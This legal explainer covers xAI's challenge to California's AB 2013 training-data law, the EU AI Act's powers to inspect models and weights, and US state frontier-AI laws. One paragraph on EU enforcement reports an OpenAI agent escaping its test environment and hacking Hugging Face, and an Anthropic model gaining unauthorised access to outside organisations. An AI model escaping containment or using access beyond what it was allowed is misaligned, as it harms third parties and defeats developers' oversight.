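*X.AI v. Bonta* is one of the first federal cases about whether a state can make AI developers publish information they regard as secret. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over AB 2013, which requires developers to describe the data they used to train their models. Developers do not have to publish weights or source code, according to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a guide to the case from CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law. A ruling for either side would therefore leave open whether a regulator may examine a model.

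### What developers must publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2013 on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California, free or paid. Under *Civil Code section 3111*, as published by Public.Law, the disclosure duty covers systems released since 1 January 2022 and applies again whenever a developer releases a new system or substantially modifies an old one.

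The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. The law lists twelve topics, which come down to these:

- who supplied or owns the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
- the number of data points, which may be a range, and their types;
- whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent;
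- whether it includes personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that AI generates.

The law exempts systems used only for security, for flying aircraft or for national defence. Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that it does not exempt trade secrets. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets developers redact them.

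The California Assembly's privacy committee wrote in its analysis of the bill that disclosure would help Californians make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use. Privacy groups and an artists' association supported the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Sokhansanj expected the attorney general to enforce it through the state's Unfair Competition Law, and noted in January 2026 that the attorney general had not yet said how detailed a high-level summary must be.

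### The summaries that developers posted

Many developers seem to have waited to see what OpenAI and Anthropic would post, according to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026). Neither company named a specific dataset.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is five short paragraphs long. Anthropic's document is longer and goes through the topics one by one. Tyler Johnston quotes and criticises Anthropic's document in his newsletter post *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?* Both companies give the size of their data in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes.

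| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, data from partners, users and human trainers, synthetic data | Public web pages, bought data, labelling services, users who opted in, its own synthetic or internal data |
| Size | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Copyright | May include protected data | May include protected material |
| Consumer information | May include it | May include it, if the sources do |
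| Collection period | From about 2018, still going on | Varies by model |
| First use | 2021 | No date |

Anthropic's figure looks far too low, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion (15,000 billion) tokens in 2024. For the collection period, Anthropic refers readers to the system card, a technical report that comes with each model, but Johnston did not find it in the card for Claude Opus 4.7.

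Johnston's strongest complaint is about books. In 2024 Anthropic hired someone to obtain "all the books in the world" and scan them, yet its summary lists only web data and third-party data as the main sources. The summary also omits the pirated books that came to light in the authors' lawsuit. Omitting the pirated books matters under AB 2013 only if Anthropic used them to develop a system it released, which the summary doesn't make clear.

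xAI posted its own summary on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued. It called this a high-level disclosure that revealed none of its trade secrets. Johnston considers xAI's and OpenAI's summaries about as vague as Anthropic's, and thinks Anthropic's may be the best of the three.

### xAI's complaint

xAI's lawyers asked for a preliminary injunction in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed on 16 January. They called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap to xAI's models.

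xAI's first claim was that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. A developer that finds good data its rivals lack can build a better model, so xAI keeps information about its datasets confidential. xAI described the datasets and how it uses them as "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

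Much of the data is public or belongs to other people, but xAI does not need to own the data to have a trade secret. Hattingh describes the claimed secret as xAI's judgments about which datasets to use and how. In its motion, xAI cites a 1991 California ruling about a customer list. Anyone can look up a customer in a phone book, but knowing which names are on the list would still be useful to a competitor.

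xAI argued that the law was a taking in two ways. The more ambitious argument was that it is a taking in itself, whatever its public benefit. xAI relied here on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers access to their land. Its second argument was that the law fails the balancing test the Court had used in *Monsanto*, which looks mainly at what the owner could reasonably expect.

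Hattingh doubts that the first argument will succeed and knows of nobody who has won with it in a trade secret case. When organisers enter a farm, the farmer loses control of it and someone else gains access, whereas publishing a secret destroys it without transferring it to anyone in particular. The difference may not matter much to an owner who loses everything either way, and a court could reasonably ask why the state should pay less for destroying property than for occupying it.

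xAI's second claim was that AB 2013 compels speech. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, had applied this principle to Musk's social media company in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. It held in 2024 that X was likely to win its challenge to a state law requiring reports on how platforms deal with certain categories of content.

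Finally, xAI claimed that the law is too vague to follow. For example, it asked whether a developer could name "the Internet" as a source or would have to list "state and federal court websites" and the "Library of Congress", according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

None of these claims relies on copyright. Copyright would not help xAI, because a statement that a company trained on court records reports a fact about a dataset and copies nothing that xAI wrote.

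### The order of 4 March 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal court in Los Angeles, denied xAI a preliminary injunction because it had not shown that it was likely to win on any of its claims. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) was online late on 4 March, although some accounts date his order to 5 March.

xAI did win one preliminary point. California had argued that the company had no standing, meaning that it faced no real harm and so could not sue. Bernal disagreed, because xAI had disclosed only part of what the law might require, did not want to disclose more, and the state would not rule out taking action against it (PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026)).

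#### Trade secrets

An owner who claims a trade secret must describe it well enough for a court to distinguish it from what everyone in the field knows. Bernal found that xAI had described the AI industry in general. It wrote that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" and that the differences matter competitively, but it did not allege that its own datasets were unique, meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or cleaned in an unusual way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection to xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

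A company in xAI's position has a reason to be vague in its complaint, which is a public document, but courts can accept sensitive evidence under seal. xAI might state under seal, for instance, that Grok trained on the archive of a particular engineering publisher, that no competitor had a licence for it, and that only thirty employees knew the publisher's name. A judge could then consider whether AB 2013 would force xAI to reveal the name.

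xAI's motion cited *Quintara v. Ruifeng*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling that treats the precision of a trade secret description as a question for later in a lawsuit. That ruling could help xAI keep its claim alive, but xAI still needed evidence to get an injunction before trial.

According to Chambers, Bernal acknowledged the "important role of datasets" in AI development and accepted that, "hypothetically", datasets and details about them could be trade secrets. xAI may therefore try again with specific evidence.

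#### Compelled speech

The outcome of the speech claim depends heavily on which test a court applies. These are the three main candidates, from hardest to easiest for the state:

| Test | What the state must show | Who favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | xAI |
| *Central Hudson* (1980) | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary | California in the trial court, and Judge Bernal |
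| *Zauderer* (1985) | The disclosure is factual and uncontroversial, and the requirement is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome | California's supporters on appeal |

Bernal started from *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit ruling on an Oregon drug-pricing law. Under that ruling, a law that requires a company to speak directly to the public generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Advertising is the clearest example of commercial speech, and a list of datasets is not an advertisement. But the Ninth Circuit has also treated disclosures as commercial when they inform people about a transaction they might make. In the passages quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Bernal concluded that AB 2013's disclosures do this for people choosing between AI models.

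xAI argued that the law's real aim was to expose biased data and so to influence what models say. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from the California Labor Federation, which had supported the bill, and that nothing in the law regulates a model's outputs. He gave the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model trained on certain medical data before relying on its answers.

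He thought the disclosures might well pass *Zauderer*, but he chose the more demanding *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. The order describes xAI as the party asking for *Zauderer*, although xAI's motion asked for strict scrutiny. PPC Land wrongly calls *Zauderer* the stricter of the two tests.

Applying *Central Hudson*, Bernal said it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from information about training data. He left open whether high-level summaries help consumers and whether a narrower law could achieve California's goal. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win its speech claim, a better chance than he gave its other claims, but he did not find success likely.

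#### Vagueness

Bernal found that the twelve topics explain what "high-level summary" means, even if the phrase is unclear by itself. xAI had objected that the law does not define "dataset", but used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint. Bernal left other questions for later, such as whether a developer must describe the data behind a model it licenses from someone else, because xAI had not said it had such a model.

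He also treated the case as a challenge only to how the law applies to xAI. In its motion, xAI had argued that the law was vague on its face too, meaning vague for everyone.

### Systems released before the law

The law reaches back to 2022, which gives xAI its best argument about upset expectations. If xAI chose a dataset in late 2023, it did so when California had no training data law and the state's trade secret statute protected confidential business information. xAI might have spent heavily on the dataset for that reason, then learned in September 2024 that it would have to describe the dataset publicly.

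The same dates make it harder for California to argue that disclosure is simply a condition of doing business in the state. A developer that dislikes the condition can keep its next model out of California, but it can't undo the release of a model that Californians have already used. xAI's argument is much weaker for data that a developer selects after September 2024, because the developer knew the terms, as Monsanto did after 1978.

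Hattingh doubts that developers could reasonably have expected secrecy even before 2024. California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and AI was a new industry that attracted much public concern. A government's silence on a subject is not a promise to leave it unregulated, and Monsanto lost its claim over its oldest data for roughly that reason.

Unlike Monsanto, xAI never handed its information to the government. Its position is closer to that of the tobacco companies in *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, which sued before reporting their ingredients, and won. xAI's motion cites that case, but courts in California don't have to follow it because it comes from another circuit.

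### How much a summary gives away

A simpler reason the takings claim may fail is that a general description reveals little. Hattingh gives the example of a developer with a clever new rule for filtering data, who could tell the public that it filters its data without explaining the rule. Sokhansanj adds that if the attorney general accepts OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries, xAI would have to explain why a similar summary would harm it more than theirs harmed them.

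xAI has since published more about a newer model. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which it prepared for the European Union, is dated 8 July, while its appeal was under way. xAI reports that the model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It ran its web crawler from January 2024 to June 2026, licensed text and images from rights holders, and trained on interactions with Grok and on synthetic data from its own models. Where the form asks for the most relevant web domains, xAI names only types, such as patent databases and community sites.

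AB 2013 requires developers to disclose several of these facts, and none of them can still be a secret for Grok 4.5. xAI could more plausibly claim secrecy for a narrower set of information, such as the names of its suppliers and the details of how it filters data. The EU summary doesn't establish anything about older models, whose training data may have been different.

If California demands little detail, it can more easily answer the takings claim, because the summaries contain no secrets. But under *Central Hudson* the state also has to show that its law directly advances consumers' interests, and a summary that lists only public data, purchased data and user data hardly helps anyone choose between chatbots. Requiring the names of datasets would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen the takings claim.

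Some uses fall between these extremes. Hattingh mentions that collection dates show where a model's knowledge may be out of date, and that knowing the sources helps researchers judge whether a model's training data included the answers to a test. Hattingh concedes that a regulator could meet some of these needs without making the information public.

### The appeal

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit registered the case as No. 26-1591 on 17 March. xAI filed its opening brief on 15 May, calling Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). One of its arguments is that the disclosures are not commercial speech at all. If the court agrees, AB 2013 would probably face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

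California answered on 15 July that information to help consumers choose a model is "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. A week later, several groups filed briefs supporting the state. In Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which 28 scholars and organisations joined, the group's lawyers compare the summary to an ingredient label. They argue that the older definition of commercial speech, speech that proposes a transaction, suits voluntary advertisements but is poorly suited to disclosures required by law. Their examples of people who might use the information include parents worried about child sexual abuse material in training data and financial advisers who have to justify the tools they use for clients.

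The group wants the Ninth Circuit to apply *Zauderer*, which would make the law easier to defend than it was before *Bernal*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a similar position, that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that make accurate product information available. The institute's support for a compelled disclosure is notable because the institute exists to defend free speech. It accepts that such laws can burden speech too much, but thinks xAI has not shown that this one does.

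Like an ingredient label, the summary describes what went into a product without giving the recipe. A shopper with a nut allergy can act on the word "peanuts", but it is less obvious what most people would do with the fact that a chatbot trained on patent databases. The comparison also doesn't settle the takings claim by itself, since the companies in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* won a case about a list of ingredients.

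The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, and developers must comply with AB 2013 in the meantime. A ruling on the injunction would decide only whether California can enforce the law against xAI while the case continues, but the court's choice of speech test would bind the trial judge. *Stolfi* may also change, because a request to put that decision on hold was pending in July.

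### Compelled speech and other AI disclosure laws

The speech claim threatens more laws than the takings claim does. A legislature can avoid most takings claims by exempting trade secrets, but an exemption doesn't help against the argument that the government may not make a company speak. A developer could make that argument against having to publish a risk assessment that contains no secrets. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, warn that a win for xAI would show how to challenge state laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks. Both work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, but Sokhansanj, who is more neutral, reaches the same conclusion and adds that the argument could affect financial, environmental and health disclosures.

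Even if California wins, those laws may be harder to defend than AB 2013. The number of tokens in a dataset is a fact about a product, but a company's assessment of whether its model could help someone build a weapon involves judgment, so a court might see it as closer to the content reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta* than to an ingredient list. A state could reply that the public's interest in avoiding a catastrophe is much stronger than a shopper's interest in training data.

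Reports that go only to a regulator keep trade secrets intact. They are probably also safer from speech claims, because Bernal distinguished laws that make companies address the public from laws that make them report to the government. Both advantages depend on the government not publishing the reports. In *X Corp.*, social media companies had to send their reports to the attorney general, who would then have posted them online.

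## What the EU AI Act lets regulators see

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, the kind of duty xAI is fighting in California. The Act goes further by letting EU officials examine the model itself. It covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so it applies to OpenAI as well as Mistral (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

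The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities are advanced enough to affect public health, security or society across the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises developers through its AI Office. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later.

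### Three levels of disclosure

The European Commission's *Article 53*, from its online edition of the Act, sets a different level of disclosure for each audience:

| Audience | What the developer provides | Treatment of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Technical documentation | The developer must include them, and officials must keep them confidential |
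| Companies that build on the model | Information about its capabilities and limits | The duty is subject to the need to protect them |
| The public | A summary of the training content | The official form asks for less detail about private sources |

The technical documentation is the most revealing. *Annex XI* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says it covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, and main design choices, with the reasons for them. Developers must also describe how they obtained, selected and filtered their data, and how much computing they used. For a model with systemic risk, they add test results and describe any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. A developer must therefore include a clever rule for filtering data, even though it could probably keep that rule out of its Californian summary.

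The list does not include the weights, so an official who read the whole file would know how many the model has but not their values.

A company that builds on a model, such as a firm making a tool for hospitals, gets less information about it than the AI Office does. *Annex XII* of the Act covers the model's architecture, its maximum input size, and the type and origin of its training data, but not the computing used or the reasons for design choices. Trade secret protection matters more for this information than for the AI Office's file, because such a company might compete with the developer and has no official duty of secrecy.

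Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two levels if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They still have to publish the summary of training content, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Published weights therefore replace documentation under the Act, although nobody can learn from them how a developer filtered its data.

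### The public summary

The form for the public summary comes with the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission explains there that it asks for specific details only where people need them to exercise their legal rights, and that it otherwise tried to preserve trade secrets. The amount of detail depends on the source of the data:

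- Developers name large public datasets.
- They say little about data they licensed from rights holders, who already know about the deal.
- They name other private datasets only if these are publicly known, and otherwise describe them in general terms.
- For data from the web, they describe their crawlers and collection dates, and list the domain names that supplied the most content.
- For synthetic data, they name any general-purpose models on the market that produced it.

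Nobody has to reveal the exact mix of sources, and the form gives the amount of data only in one of three broad ranges.

The list of domains must cover the top 10 per cent by amount of content taken, or the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains for smaller companies. A novelist whose website ranked below the cutoff would not find it there. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer questions from people in this position. xAI's summary for Grok 4.5 gives only types of domain, which seems to fall short of the listing rule, although xAI could point out that the notice also calls for a "summarised narrative form".

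The rule on synthetic data could help developers that complain of distillation. If DeepSeek had trained a model on Claude's answers and offered it in the EU, it would have to name Claude on the form. Anthropic had to infer the copying from patterns in user accounts. A company that hid its accounts from Anthropic might also leave Claude off the form, but it would risk a fine.

### The Code of Practice

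Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) summarises its documentation rules, under which signatories keep a record of each model, update it and disclose it when asked. The standard form marks which entries are for the AI Office and which are for companies that build on the model. Signatories send the AI Office its entries only on request, and the Act's confidentiality rules apply to whatever they send.

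The Code's safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, asks signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and risk reports where the public needs them to assess or reduce the risks. Signatories may first remove sensitive commercial information, as developers may under California's SB 53.

A developer that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way. The Commission also takes a signatory's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

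### When the Commission can demand weights

The European Commission's simplest power under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act is to request a developer's technical documentation and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer complies. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without reliable information about what models can do.

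The AI Office can also test a model itself. Under Article 92, it can request access through an API (an interface that other software uses to query the model) or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article does not mention weights.

The EU AI Act's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), took effect on 10 August 2026 and list access to model weights alongside source code and the computers that host the model. The European Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and for the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. Developers could have expected weights to be included because the draft rules already covered them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

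An evaluator might need access to a model's weights to check a safety measure. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. The evaluator can see the refusals through an API, but access to the weights also lets the evaluator train the model a little further and find out whether the refusals disappear, which would matter if someone stole the weights.

A demand for weights has to meet several conditions:

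1. The AI Office needs a reason to evaluate the model. Either the answers to its questions were insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk.
2. It must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.
3. The Commission must issue a decision that gives the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and specifies the parts of the model it wants and how the developer should provide them.
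4. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and officials may ask only for data that is strictly necessary.

These conditions are closer to the CFTC's revised plan for trading code than to its original one. They also suggest that the Commission would normally have to ask for access on the developer's machines rather than a copy. The rules do not prohibit asking for a copy, but few evaluations would strictly need one.

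A developer could argue in court that the procedural rules go too far, since the Commission cannot use them to add powers that the Act lacks. The argument looks weak because the Act's phrase "including source code" only gives an example, and it would be odd to let officials examine the program that runs a model but not the weights that determine what the model does.

Neither article lets officials enter a developer's offices and take the file. If a developer refuses access, Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

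The Commission can also restrict a model or remove it from the market. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. For a large developer, losing European customers could cost more than the fine.

### What officials must keep confidential

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* reproduces the Act's main confidentiality rule. The Commission and everyone else who applies the Act must protect intellectual property, trade secrets and source code. They must secure the data they collect and delete it once they no longer need it. Weights are not on the list by name, but they are confidential business information if the developer keeps them secret.

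Outside experts who evaluate a model for the Commission have the same duty of confidentiality. Before appointing them, the Commission checks their security arrangements and any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. It can dismiss an expert who fails to protect a secret.

Secrets can still reach more people if the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. If its file on one developer includes test reports from another, the accused developer's outside lawyers and technical experts may normally read those reports in full after agreeing not to pass them on, but its employees may not. The Commission can ask a company to justify each claim of business secrecy, and may treat the information as not confidential if the company does not answer. It can also disclose a genuine secret if it finds an overriding interest in doing so, though the owner gets a week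 to object.

### The trade secrets directive

The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive defines a trade secret much as American law does, and requires member states to protect it against theft and breach of confidence. Article 1 preserves laws that require owners to disclose secrets to the public or to authorities for reasons of public interest, so an owner cannot use the directive to refuse a regulator. Under article 3, acquiring or disclosing a secret is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. An AI Office evaluator who examines weights under the AI Act therefore does not misappropriate them.

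The AI Act's confidentiality rule does not require officials to keep a trade secret confidential in the cases covered by article 5 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, which protects journalists and people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, among others. A developer therefore cannot rely on the rule to hide misconduct.

The directive does not provide compensation for disclosure required by law. A developer could still argue that a demand infringes its property rights under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights or goes further than necessary. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, by contrast, much depended on what the company had reason to expect when it submitted its data.

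### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice's ruling in a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract is a useful guide to handling claimed trade secrets. A mobile phone company refused a customer, named in the case as CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated CK a poor credit risk in an automated check. CK asked how the agency had reached its result. EU data protection law gives people subject to such automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the agency claimed that its method was a trade secret.

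The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to CK's data. A complex formula would not be enough, and Steptoe, an American law firm, notes that the explanation need not be complex. If the agency believed that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the agency's interests against CK's. The Court also held that Austria could not decide this in advance with a rule that normally put business secrets first.

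The ruling prevents a company from deciding alone whether its secrecy claim is valid. If the Court's approach applied to the secret risk scores that Katyal describes, the company would at least have to show a judge the relevant information.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* interprets data protection law and concerns automated decisions about individuals, so it does not help someone who only wants to know how a chatbot was trained. Its procedure for balancing interests fits the AI Act well, though, because the technical documentation already goes to an authority in confidence. But the Act gives the public no right to start that procedure, so a researcher who wants to see a developer's documentation cannot ask a court to do the balancing.

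### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were not simple, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

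Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave to outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including those that had not published the training data form. Many developers had provided only sketchy summaries, or none.

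The question about theft shows that the Commission also wants weights to stay secret. A stolen model could run without the developer's safeguards, so a regulator that leaked weights would create the risk it was trying to prevent.

According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a first request gets a second one, and risks a fine only after that. The Act does not distinguish between first and second requests, so the Commission seems to have chosen this procedure.

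An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, the Commission disclosed that it had questioned both companies after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. It is unclear whether these questions were part of the August requests. By late November, the Commission had asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

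Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could even recall models. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts are less sure how far the powers extend. One reason for doubt may be that the Act's definitions exclude models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, so an agent that misbehaves during internal testing may fall outside the Act. The Commission can still ask how the developer secures the models it has released. By contrast, the confidential summaries under California's SB 53 specifically concern risks from internal use.

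As of early December, no published account reported that the Commission had evaluated a model under article 92, demanded weights or fined a developer. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to simplify it and to delay its rules for high-risk uses of AI. The Commission's updated text, which marks the amendments, shows no changes to the provisions on disclosure (article 53), requests for information (article 91), evaluations (article 92) or fines (article 101).

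### Objections from both sides

Steptoe warns developers that the Act's transparency and documentation duties "can undermine secrecy", and advises them to also rely on contracts, technical barriers and patents. The warning applies most to the public summary, which competitors can read. The risk depends on how much detail the EU eventually requires. In March 2026 the European Parliament called for an itemised list of every copyright work used in training, which would reveal a developer's whole selection of protected material. The call does not bind the Commission, whose form requires much less detail.

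Developers also worry that confidential access could lead to a leak. The procedural rules let the Commission order a developer to switch off logging of evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the test require. This keeps the test questions from the developer, but it might also keep the developer from noticing that someone is copying its weights. The Commission decides how much logging to switch off, and a sensible compromise would hide the questions but still record large data transfers.

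Critics think the Act leaves too much hidden. Kochetkov objects that the public summary is authors' only routine source of information about training data, yet the disclosure duty produces documents suited to regulators rather than to the people who would act on them. Criticism of the rule on private datasets is fair, because a developer can leave a dataset unnamed as long as it is not publicly known. A buyer and seller can therefore keep a dataset off the form by not publicizing their deal.

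Others are more concerned about checking than publication. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued in a letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing and test results, and to use its full range of powers, from evaluations to fines. This criticism seems stronger than the complaint about trade secrets, because secrecy gives a developer no right to refuse the AI Office, whereas the Office can test only as many models as its staff can manage.

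### Whether copyright in weights matters

None of these duties depends on whether copyright covers model weights. The Act requires developers to respect copyright in the works they train on, and the public summary is partly meant to help authors enforce their rights, but the Act does not address who, if anyone, owns a copyright in the model. If the Court of Justice held that copyright or the EU database right protected weights, the Commission could still demand access on the same conditions, and its officials would still have to keep the weights confidential.

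The open-source exemption is the part of the Act that comes closest to depending on copyright, because it requires a licence that lets others use, modify and distribute the model. If copyright does not protect the weights, that licence may be only a contract. But the developer has published the weights either way, so a regulator would have little reason to refuse the exemption on that ground.

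## US state frontier laws and what auditors may see

EU officials can ask to examine a model's weights. The three US states with comprehensive laws on frontier developers, California, New York and Illinois, rely mainly on documents that developers write about themselves. Illinois will also require private audits, and the auditors will have a right to read passages that developers may withhold from the state.

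California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, both take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

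### What the three laws require

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy most of California's definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a company that trains such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

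The laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight, or evading its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they decide whether a model poses such a risk, what they do if it does, and how they protect unreleased weights from theft.

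| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for each new model | The same, but the framework must go into detail | The same from 2028 (risk summaries from 2027), plus each audit report and a summary of it |
| What goes to the state | Confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports within 15 days | The same summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and the redacted audit report |
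| Trade secrets in published documents | Developers may redact them | Developers may redact them | Developers may redact them |
| Justification and full text | Developers must justify redactions and keep the full text for five years | The same | The same, but they must keep the full audit report for longer |
| What an auditor must get | No audit duty | No audit duty | All "reasonably necessary" materials, including the full text of published documents |

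Smaller companies that train a frontier model have lighter duties. They publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report incidents. A model trained with less computing than the threshold needs no report, however capable it is. New York's first version of the RAISE Act would also have covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the computing cost more than $5 million. The rewritten law does not cover these models.

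Under all three laws, the theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer that discovered a competitor had copied its weights would usually not have to tell the state. The first version of New York's law would have required a report whenever a theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of serious harm.

### What lawmakers took out

California and New York both considered giving outsiders more access. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, but the enacted law does not. Lawmakers later removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public reports, leaving only the confidential summaries, according to a California Legislature analysis of the amendments. The same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

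New York's lawmakers gave up more disclosure when they rewrote their law. The earlier version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), would have let state officials read a developer's safety protocol on request, and the developer could have withheld only what federal law required it to withhold. Officials would therefore have seen most trade secrets in the protocol. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

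Neither provision survived, but the state's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law, may consider a rule requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The law does not specify whether such a rule could require the full text.

Trade secret law did not require these cuts, because a secret survives confidential disclosure to an official.

### How redaction works

All three laws let a developer redact trade secrets, as well as anything it must withhold to protect its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. When the developer explains a redaction, it does not have to reveal the redacted information.

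In this invented extract from a framework, a developer uses three of the permitted reasons:

| Full text | Published text |
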